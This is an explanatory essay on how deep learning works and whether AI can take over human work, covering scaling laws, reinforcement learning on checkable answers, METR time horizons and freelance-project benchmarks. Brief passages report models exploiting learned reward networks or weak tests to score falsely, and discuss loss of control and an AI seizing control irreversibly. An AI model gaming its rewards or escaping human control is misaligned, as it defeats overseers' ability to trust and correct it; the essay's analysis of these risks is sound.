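# Can deep learning replace human work, and does that threaten civilisation?

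## What is deep learning, and what exactly is being claimed about it?

Deep learning is a method of building computer programs by training them instead of writing rules by hand. Engineers set up a neural network, a mathematical function with many layers and a very large number of adjustable values called weights. They feed it examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. Most of the well-known AI systems of the past decade use this method, including chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, image generators, and the programs that beat the best human Go players.

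A claim about deep learning has moved from specialist circles into ordinary politics. The claim is roughly that neural networks now do work that only people used to do, and that this leads towards the destruction of human civilisation or a permanent loss of human control over it. The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, recalls that in 2023 hundreds of AI researchers signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that build the most capable models.

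### The claim in four steps

People usually state the claim as a single thought, but it has four parts, and a person could accept any number of them:

1. AI can do tasks that people do.
2. Organisations use AI to do those tasks in place of people.
3. This opens a route to catastrophe, either through what the systems can do or through society's dependence on them.
4. The world is likely to go down that route.

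Test scores are evidence of whether AI can do a task. Determining whether it does the task in place of people requires hiring records and employment figures. A claim that AI could cause a catastrophe must explain how, supported if possible by the observed behaviour of AI systems. How likely that catastrophe is depends on how developers, governments and everyone else will respond, which no experiment on a model can determine.

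One part of the claim can hold without the next. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis by more than 100 experts, reported that leading systems had reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad questions. They found no effect on overall employment at that date, only some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. Farm machinery displaced most agricultural workers in rich countries without endangering the species, so anyone who sees a danger in displacement by AI has to explain what is different this time. Nuclear weapons have made a global catastrophe possible since the middle of the twentieth century, but none has happened so far.

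Klainerman makes the same point about mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the Clay Institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems. As many as 10,000 AI agents had worked on it together. Klainerman grants that such feats are impressive but argues that they do not show that AI can invent new theories or sustain recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn. This seems right about what the feats show, but it addresses only one way that capable AI could lead to catastrophe. A person could misuse a very capable system, or a government could hand its decisions to one, even if the system could not improve itself.

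The four parts also do not strictly build on one another. A very capable system inside a single laboratory could in principle do great damage while employment figures hardly changed. How quickly workers are replaced is therefore weak evidence about whether civilisation is at risk.

### How a neural network learns

The basic unit of deep learning is an artificial neuron, which multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and compares the sum with a threshold. The online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, in its chapter *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits*, gives the example of someone deciding whether to go to a cheese festival. There are three inputs, each 1 for yes or 0 for no: whether the weather is good, whether a partner wants to come, and whether the festival is near public transport. The weights are 6, 2 and 2, and the threshold is 5. In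 good weather the sum is at least 6, so the neuron outputs 1 (go) whatever the other answers are. In bad weather the sum cannot exceed 4, so the output is 0. Lowering the threshold to 3, with no other change to the program, makes the neuron also output 1 in bad weather if the partner wants to come and the festival is near public transport.

A neuron whose output jumps between 0 and 1 is hard to train, because a small change in a weight either does nothing or flips the output. The textbook therefore replaces the jump with a smooth curve, the sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the weighted sum minus the threshold. With the original festival numbers, good weather alone gives $z = 6 - 5 = 1$ and an output of 0.73. A rainy day with a willing partner and a nearby station gives $z = 4 - 5 = -1$ and an output of 0.27.

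Training also needs a measure of error, which researchers call the loss. Suppose that on just such a rainy day the person did in fact go, so the correct output was 1. One common loss is half the squared difference between the correct output and the actual one, here $(1 - 0.27)^2/2$, or about 0.27. Calculus then gives the slope of the loss for each weight, meaning how fast the loss changes as that weight changes. In this case the slope is about −0.14 for the partner and transport weights. For the weather weight it is zero, because the weather input was 0 and the weight played no part. The method called gradient descent moves every weight a little way against its slope:

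$$w \rightarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial C}{\partial w}$$

Here $C$ is the loss and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. With a learning rate of 1, the partner and transport weights rise from 2 to 2.14 and the threshold falls from 5 to 4.86. For the same rainy day, the output is now 0.36 and the loss falls to 0.20. Training consists of an enormous number of such corrections.

A network arranges neurons in layers, and the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. "Deep" refers to the number of layers. Bengio and colleagues describe a network for images in which early layers detect edges and simple shapes, and later layers combine these into faces or objects. These features emerge from the corrections to the weights rather than from engineers' choices, which is one reason researchers still have a poor understanding of how large models work internally.

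Depth makes the slopes harder to compute, since a weight near the input affects the loss only by way of every layer after it. Take two neurons in a row. An input $x$ feeds the first, which outputs $h = \sigma(w_1 x)$, and $h$ feeds the second, which outputs $a = \sigma(w_2 h)$. If $y$ is the correct answer, the two slopes are

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial w_2} = (a-y)\,a(1-a)\,h \qquad \frac{\partial C}{\partial w_1} = (a-y)\,a(1-a)\,w_2\,h(1-h)\,x$$

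Both expressions begin with the same factors. The algorithm called backpropagation computes these shared factors once, at the output, and reuses them as it works backwards through the layers. This saves enough computation to make large networks possible. Nudging each weight separately and measuring the result would take one run of the network per weight, or billions of runs for a single correction. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimate that the backward pass, which yields every slope, takes about twice as much computation as one forward run.

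Estimating the slopes from a small random batch of examples reduces the computation further. With 60,000 training images and batches of ten, each estimate takes 1/6,000 of the computation of a full pass and still points roughly downhill. The textbook's 74-line program for reading handwritten digits gets more than 96% of them right.

The loss is only a stand-in for what the designer wants. The designer of the digit reader cares about how many images it gets right, but that count does not change smoothly with the weights, so the program minimises squared error instead. The stand-in and the goal hardly differ for digits, but they can differ a great deal when the goal is a helpful answer or sound legal advice. Much of the field's later history is a search for better stand-ins.

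### From labelled photographs to agents

Results from before 2025 are weak evidence of what AI can do now. They matter here because current systems still use the components each one introduced.

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a network, later known as AlexNet, in the ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The correct label was missing from AlexNet's five best guesses in 15.3% of cases, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry. AlexNet had about 60 million weights. It was trained on 1.2 million photographs, all labelled by people, using two graphics processors, chips designed for video games that perform many calculations at once. Backpropagation was already decades old. The new finding was that, with enough labelled data and parallel hardware, features learned by a deep network beat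 features that experts had designed by hand.

Labels could not make a program better than the people who supplied them, and in Go even the best players often cannot say which move is right. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, combined two networks in a system called AlphaGo. A "policy network" proposed moves, a "value network" estimated who would win from a given position, and a search procedure used both to look ahead. AlphaGo first learned to imitate human experts. It then played against versions of itself, and the algorithm adjusted the weights to favour choices that led to wins, which is called reinforcement learning. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion 5–0. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, 4–1, a decade earlier than expected according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*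 page. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, recounts that commentators at first thought one of its moves in the second game was a mistake, but about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. A successor, AlphaZero, learned without human games, from the rules alone. However, Go has an advantage that most human work lacks, because its rules determine the outcome of every game and no extra work is needed to judge the result.

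Language needed a different piece. Earlier networks for text worked through a sentence one position at a time, carrying a running summary forward, and this kept them from making full use of parallel hardware. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, replaced the running summary with a mechanism called attention, in a design they named the transformer. For each token (a word or a piece of one) the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It scores the token's query against the keys of the tokens in the text, converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, and takes the corresponding weighted average of the values:

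$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The softmax function converts the scores into shares. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The divisor, the square root of the key's length $d_k$, keeps the scores from growing so large that the slopes vanish. In "the cup slid off the shelf because it was wet", attention lets the network's representation of "it" draw mostly on "shelf". Computation grows with the square of the text's length, but the network handles all positions at once during training. After three and a half days of training on eight processors, the larger version scored 28.4 on a standard English-to-German test that compares machine output with human translations. The previous best was more than two points lower.

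A transformer can train on raw text without labels, because the next word in the text is itself the correct answer. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that word: 0.69 if the model gave it 50%, 4.6 if it gave it 1%. Kaplan and colleagues measured how this loss falls as models grow and found a simple curve. With $N$ as the number of weights and $N_c$ as a constant,

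$$L(N) = (N_c/N)^{0.076}$$

so that doubling the weights multiplies the loss by about 0.95. By the same formula, halving the loss through size alone would take roughly 9,000 times as many weights. Through computation, for which the exponent is 0.050, it would take about a million times as much. Those are poor returns, but they were predictable ones: the trend in computation held over eight orders of magnitude, and a company could estimate the gain from a larger training run before paying for it. By early 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues, developers ran this first stage of training for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

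The curve is fitted to data from one way of building models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, calls it a local empirical model because the slope differs between experimental regimes. The curve describes errors in predicting text, and its formula does not give the error level at which a model can debug a program or draft a contract.

Predicting text well is also different from doing what a user asks. A model that has only seen raw text may continue a question with more questions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions. People compared pairs of outputs, and their preferences supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. The resulting InstructGPT models had the same architecture as GPT-3 and differed only in this extra training on human data, but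 they followed explicit instructions more reliably. Because people are too slow to rate every output, a second network usually learns to predict their preferences and scores the outputs instead. The model can then learn to produce outputs that the second network wrongly scores highly.

In mathematics and programming, a simple program can do the scoring. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on this kind of training, nobody has to demonstrate how to reach an answer if the answer can be checked. The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI published a detailed recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question, the model writes 16 answers. A program compares each final result with the known one, or runs the code against a set of tests, and gives each answer a reward; nobody grades the reasoning. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation.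 If 4 of the 16 answers are right and a right answer earns 1, each right answer gets a score of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make text like the right answers more probable. During training, the model's score on the AIME, a difficult American school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew longer and began to include checks and changes of approach that no one had shown it. Systems that write out intermediate steps like this before answering are called reasoning models.

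Agents came from combining such models with tools. Software around the model, called scaffolding, gives it access to a browser, a terminal or a store of notes. The model writes a command, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model writes the next command. The basic learning rule is unchanged, but the model can now carry out tasks that take many steps. Many of these tasks end in a state that a program can inspect.

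### Why work with checkable answers improved fastest

A program that checks answers takes little compute and can run continuously. It is also much harder to exploit than a neural network trained to score them, so training can continue for longer. In the experiment just described, DeepSeek used checkable rewards for 10,400 steps. When it later added rewards from networks that predict human preferences, it used them only in the last 400 steps of a 1,700-step stage, because longer training led the model to exploit the scoring network.

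If all 16 answers are wrong, however, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, says the main difficulty is that successes may be rare, although the rewards are less noisy than human preferences. The method therefore depends on a model that already gets some answers right, which training on large amounts of text provides. This helps to explain why a technique familiar from Go took years to produce good results in language.

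The measured trends fit this account. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of AI capability and found strong evidence of a speed-up on three, with reasoning models improving roughly two to three times as fast as other models. All three rely heavily on mathematics and programming. The fourth, which allowed models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI warns that progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up similarly. It also notes that several changes arrived within a few months of one another, including heavier reinforcement learning and more computation when models are used, so the trend lines cannot show how much each contributed. Work that a program can grade is easier both to train on and to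 build a benchmark from, so progress elsewhere could be slower or merely harder to see.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions and games as the domains where answers can be checked, but warns that a model may find incorrect solutions that pass the check, for instance by exploiting weak tests. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes training in which a language model marks each response against a checklist and gives partial credit. This extends the method to instructions that no program can verify exactly, but the marks are noisier and incomplete work earns some reward.

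One of Klainerman's reasons for doubt is that language models learn from finished texts, which leave out the thinking that produced them. This is a fair description of training on raw text, but it applies less well to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. There, the model produces its own attempts, and the algorithm reinforces whatever leads to a right answer, whether or not a human ever wrote it down. The objection is still serious in a narrower form, because a program can check a proof, but no known program can check whether a new concept was worth inventing. Much paid work, such as teaching a school lesson or negotiating, can't be checked by a program either.

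### Being able to do the work, and taking it over

Three terms help make the claim that deep learning can replace human work more precise. *Capability* means that a system can complete a task to a stated standard under stated conditions. *Deployment*, as Bengio and colleagues use the word, means making a system available for its intended use, inside or outside the company that built it. *Displacement* means that people stop doing a task because a machine does it.

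A program can outperform people at a task without replacing them. Go programs have outplayed every human for about a decade, yet professionals still play, because spectators want to watch people and players want to compete with one another. *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* reports that banks use neural networks to process cheques and post offices use them to read handwritten addresses. Their deployment makes it likely that clerks were displaced, but only a count of the clerks who used to do the reading would measure how many.

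Capability does not guarantee successful deployment, because results on tests before release do not reliably predict how useful a system will be in practice. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evaluation gap". Deployment does not guarantee job loss either, because a job combines several tasks with responsibility for them. A translator drafts, but also asks the client about ambiguous clauses and answers for mistakes. If a model takes over the drafting, it has displaced people from one task, and the job may shrink, change or disappear depending on what the remaining tasks and responsibility are worth. Displacement can also happen without dismissals, when a firm does not advertise its next vacancy.

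### Which catastrophe?

The second half of the claim is even vaguer. "The end of civilisation" can mean at least three things, and a forecast for one does not apply to the others.

*Extinction* means that no humans are left. *Collapse* means that people survive but the institutions and technology of civilisation do not. *Existential catastrophe*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, applies that term only to events that destroy humanity's long-term potential, which can happen even if the species survives indefinitely. It counts a collapse only if it is both global and irreversible. A collapse from which people later recover is a lesser kind of global catastrophe, however many die. The review *Extinction of the human species* also notes that only some global catastrophes would lead to extinction.

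*Disempowerment* is the permanent loss of humanity's ability to decide its own future. Extinction would trivially cause it, but the distinctive case is one in which people survive. That case resembles the "unrecoverable dystopia" that the philosopher Ord (2020) describes in *The precipice*, alongside extinction and unrecoverable collapse, as a civilisation that remains intact but is locked into a terrible form. The two concepts differ because Ord's dystopia has to be a bad world, with little or no value. If humanity lived comfortably under AI systems it could never again overrule, it would be disempowered, but whether it would also be living in a dystopia is disputed.

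Bengio and colleagues use *loss of control*, a separate concept, for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. In principle, this could involve a single system that does limited harm. It becomes disempowerment only when it is permanent and extends to humanity's future as a whole.

These distinctions affect the probabilities that people give. A person's probability for "extinction or permanent disempowerment" can never be lower than their probability for extinction alone, and may be much higher, so two experts with identical expectations can appear to disagree if their questionnaires use different words. Even careful definitions can leave ambiguity. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Greaves asks whether the term should apply to how the future actually turns out or to its prospects at the time of the event. Suppose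 that an AI system seizes control irreversibly in circumstances that nearly always end badly, but by luck the result is a good world. The seizure was a catastrophe if the term refers to prospects but not if it refers to outcomes, although humanity lost the power to decide its own future either way.

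## Which tasks can AI now do as well as skilled people?

AI systems now match or beat skilled people on many programming and mathematics tasks when the instructions are clear and someone can check the answer. They do worse when success is a matter of judgment. The best-known measurements come from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR estimates each system's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to complete tasks on which the system has a 50% success rate.

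### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, each scored by a program. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take people a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes them 9 minutes, writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and making a financial program run much faster on graphics processors takes 8 hours.

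METR first hired and timed professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, who had about five years' experience on average. They had the same tools as the AI and earned bonuses for succeeding and for working fast. METR defines the length of a task as the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the influence of one very slow person. For example, the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. The researchers collected more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours of work. They had to estimate the time for 21 tasks.

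AI agents then attempted the same tasks, about eight times each. For tasks with a graded score, METR set the pass mark at the level of human performance.

The last step is to fit a curve for each model. Success becomes less likely as tasks get longer, and METR describes the decline with the sigmoid function σ, the same S-shaped curve that smooths the output of an artificial neuron:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\ln h - \ln t)\big)$$

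Here $p$ is the probability of success, $t$ is the time the task takes a person, and $h$ and $\beta$ are fitted to the data. When $t = h$, the expression in brackets is zero and $p$ is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The slope $\beta$ describes how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer.

The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate. The sigmoid function reaches 0.8 when its input is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is

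$$t_{80} = h \cdot 4^{-1/\beta}$$

If the slope $\beta$ is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and the formula for success simplifies to $p = h/(h+t)$. A model with a one-hour 50% horizon would then have an 80% chance of completing a 15-minute task and a 20% chance of completing a four-hour task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model Kwa and colleagues tested, was close to this, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Across their models, the 50% horizon was generally about five times the 80% horizon, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.86.

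With the illustrative slope, a 99% horizon would be 1/99 of the 50% horizon, so a model that completes 27-hour tasks half the time would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes or less. Nobody has measured a 99% horizon directly. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its running record of results, that doing so would require many more very short tasks and that the result would be sensitive to any broken ones.

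A two-hour horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person. The 50% success rate applies across tasks, not to each one. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. According to METR, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

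A 50% success rate also looks less poor when compared with people's results. In the original study, only 286 of people's 558 attempts at the longer tasks counted as successful.

### From one hour to 27 hours

| Date of measurement | Model | 50% time horizon | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | original set of 170 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | original set |
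| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 50 minutes | original set |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | enlarged set of 228 |
| November 2026 | best public models | up to 27 hours | new, harder tasks |

The figure for Opus 4.5 appears in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a co-author of the original study. The last row comes from METR's November 20 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Twenty-seven hours is about three and a half eight-hour days, though some press accounts describe it as longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the figure of a working week to the news site The Information.

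Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled every 212 days from 2019 to early 2025 (95% confidence interval 171 to 249 days), which is a little more than threefold growth a year. Kinniment and colleagues now put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year ($2^{12/3.6} \approx 10$).

The first and last entries in the table imply a somewhat slower pace. The horizon grew from one hour to 27 in the 20 months between the two reports. That is 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months, which amounts to about sevenfold growth a year. Doubling every 3.6 months would have brought the horizon to about 47 hours. The difference may arise because growth sped up along the way, or because the dates are those of the reports, not of the models' releases. The tasks also changed, so the two horizons are not directly comparable. In a January update, METR (2026) enlarged the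 set by 34% and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and the November tasks are harder again. Even the slower estimate is well above the trend that held until 2025.

Kwa and colleagues had projected that AI would reach a horizon of one working month, 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. If the horizon starts at 27 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach that length around September 2027. This calculation is not a forecast, and the measurements become less certain as the horizon grows. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, gives more weight to the number of long tasks the model solved. Of the 19 software tasks in the set estimated to take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some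 of the time, but only four reliably. By May 2026 METR had warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

Cotra's forecasts show how hard it is to predict the trend while it is under way. In January 2026, her median guess for the end of the year was 24 hours. In March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she raised it to more than 100 hours on tasks like those in METR's set. The November figure of 27 hours is much closer to her first guess, but METR obtained it on harder tasks, so it does not show that the second was wrong.

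Cotra also doubts that the measure will stay meaningful for tasks that take several weeks. Five people can't usefully share the debugging of one failing test, because each step depends on the one before. But a month-long software project can usually be divided into parts, and a project of several years nearly always can. If every long project could be divided, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could complete projects of any size, with some acting as managers and others as workers. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task. Her one tentative example of a year-long task that can't be divided into shorter ones is a mathematician's struggle with a hard conjecture.

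### Three mathematical results

AI produced several results of that kind in 2026. A time horizon cannot describe them because no person had ever finished the tasks. The results involved different kinds of work.

The Navier–Stokes problem is whether a three-dimensional fluid flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth for ever or can break down. The Clay Institute had stated precisely what would count as an answer in either direction, so OpenAI's agents had to settle a well-defined question, using mathematics that specialists had been developing for decades.

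The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the points where the zeta function equals zero, except one well-understood family, lie on a single straight line. This implies tight limits on how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. A proof made with AI settled the hypothesis in November 2026. The statement had been fixed for 167 years and most specialists believed it, so the work consisted of finding a proof.

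The third result concerns the multiplication of two square tables of numbers, each with $n$ rows and $n$ columns. The method taught in schools takes about $n^3$ operations, and decades of research had brought the exponent down from 3 to about 2.37. In October 2026 OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, which outside researchers have since re-proved. For $n = 10{,}000$, this reduces the school method's trillion operations to a billion, ignoring constant factors, which can be large enough to make such methods useless in practice. On November 24 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that no method can do better, as Maier (2026) describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. The proof contradicts the expectation of many researchers that the true exponent was 2.

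On these problems AI did better than the best specialists, who had tried for decades and failed. It used resources no mathematician has, such as thousands of agents for Navier–Stokes. People had posed all three problems, and each had an answer that other mathematicians or a proof-checking program could verify. The results don't settle Klainerman's doubt about whether AI can decide which new theories are worth building, and we can infer little from them about work that doesn't end in a proof.

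### Driving

METR's tasks take place on a computer. For physical work, the largest body of evidence comes from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo made the comparison itself, and the result depends on which human drivers count as comparable, but the difference is large.

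On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo, which says there were no injuries or collisions, then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Its cars still gave more than half a million rides a week on city streets. By the end of the month, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, as Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

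Waymo's cars do better than people on crash rate, the measure that matters most to passengers, but they cannot yet handle every situation that people can. The crash rate averages over millions of ordinary miles, in which a machine that never gets tired or distracted has an advantage. Almost any licensed driver would understand what a row of police cars across the lanes means, but such scenes are too rare to affect the average much.

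### Objections to the measurements

METR's task set consists mainly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, fields where AI is unusually strong. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) addressed this objection by applying the method to other tasks, including self-driving and operating a computer through its screen. It found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from very different starting points. Horizons in mathematics resembled those in software, while horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The findings therefore support the trend, but not the claim that "27 hours" applies to work in general.

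The tasks are also tidier than real work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises them as unrealistic, and notes how often people share the graph to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. Kwa and colleagues at METR had tried to measure this problem by rating the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear feedback, limited resources or the need to coordinate in real time. Each additional point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success rates on tasks of less than an hour nevertheless rose by about 40 percentage points on both the messier and the tidier tasks. But the average task scored only 3.2 out of 16 for messiness and none scored above 8, so the results don't show whether AI has made similar progress on work as messy as writing a good research paper, which would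 score between 9 and 15.

More recent data from inside AI companies are less favourable to METR's reply. OpenAI and Google have published figures on how their models perform on tasks set by their own staff. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart. Faisal reports that, at an 80% success rate, Naam's figures for real work come to about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. The extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long, or roughly nine and six hours. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolated, which contradicts the idea that real work follows the same trend from a lower base. The comparison is rough, since Naam derived the METR side from a general index of capability rather than from METR's tests of the same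 models. However, neither company has an obvious reason to understate what its models can do, and a rough method alone is unlikely to explain a thirtyfold gap.

A smaller test had a similar result. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Tests built from paid freelance projects, such as the Remote Labor Index, are even closer to actual employment.

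Part of the gap arises because the skilled people METR timed were experts in their field but new to the project. When METR tried the method on a few repairs to its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. If the same ratio held for longer tasks, 27 hours of a contractor's time would correspond to between 1.5 and 5.4 hours for someone who knew the project well. METR accepts this and compares its figures to the work of a new hire or a freelancer, so an employer who wants to replace experienced staff needs a different comparison.

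The human times are a further weakness. METR has few long tasks, and timing people on them is expensive because two attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist labour. Faisal notes that most of the human times in the November set are estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. An error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for people's failed attempts would raise them by 28–47%. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

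A more basic criticism is that AI capability has no natural unit. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at any temperature, but Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has no equivalent, so a statement such as "AI is improving exponentially" may describe the measure more than the capability. Measuring tasks by how long they take people doesn't solve this, because the same increase in time doesn't always add the same difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes part of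 the earlier growth less impressive and the later growth more so.

*How to game the METR plot* also suggests that, because METR assumes a logistic curve, a new model that solves even one more task is almost certain to continue the trend. METR also mostly adds models that it expects to advance the frontier. There are few enough long tasks for this to affect the exact figures. But the curve only converts successes into hours, so no choice of curve could have raised the estimate from 59 minutes to 27 hours if models had stopped solving longer tasks.

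The horizon excludes work whose quality no program can score. METR added a few such tasks in November. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers judged whether they would use them. The researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models did improve somewhat at designing tests. METR rated the designs of one recent model, Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. There are still too few tasks of this type to draw a trend line for judgment like the one for software.

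## Can AI do whole jobs, or only parts of them?

AI can now complete some whole freelance projects, but it still fails at most of them. No test has shown it doing everything that a skilled job involves. Projects are harder to grade than the tasks behind METR's time horizons, because a person has to judge whether a client would accept an animation or a floor plan.

### Paid freelance projects

The broadest test of whole projects is the Remote Labor Index, which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety runs with Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training AI. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025, *Remote Labor Index*) bought most of the projects from experienced freelancers on the platform Upwork. They collected 550 projects and kept 240, in 23 fields such as animation, architecture, audio production and data analysis. Each consists of a brief, the files needed and the professional's finished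 version. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few large ones raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

An AI agent gets the brief and the files and has to deliver finished work without asking questions. Three evaluators compare its files with the professional's and decide by majority whether they satisfy the brief as well as the professional's do, so that a reasonable client would accept them. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but a design could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards.

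The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that they are reliable because almost all the work failed. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% of the work would agree about 95% of the time. In a harder test, evaluators compared two agents' versions of the same project and could prefer either one or call a tie. They agreed in 57% of cases, compared with 33% expected by chance, and directly contradicted each other in only 6%.

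In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, completed six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Those six were cheaper than average and made up only 1.2% of the total price. By July 2026 Anthropic's model Fable 5 had completed 38 projects (15.8%), according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The newsletter Import AI (2026) gave the figure as 16.1% early that month, but the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page also lists 15.8%. The next best models were Opus 4.8, with 8.3%, and GPT-5.5, with 6.3%. If the projects were a random sample of similar work, the margin of error would put Fable 5's completion rate between about 12% and 21%. These results predate Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the current rate is probably higher.

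Some of the rise comes from better test conditions. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for Epoch AI, points out that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. In July each agent had up to 24 hours and a desktop with more than 30 professional applications. A second agent criticised the work, and the first kept revising it until the second approved it or the budget ran out. But these changes can't explain most of the improvement. Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4% after the developers extended the time limit and installed more software, and Fable 5 passed nearly twice as many projects as Opus 4.8 in the same July set-up, though with a larger budget.

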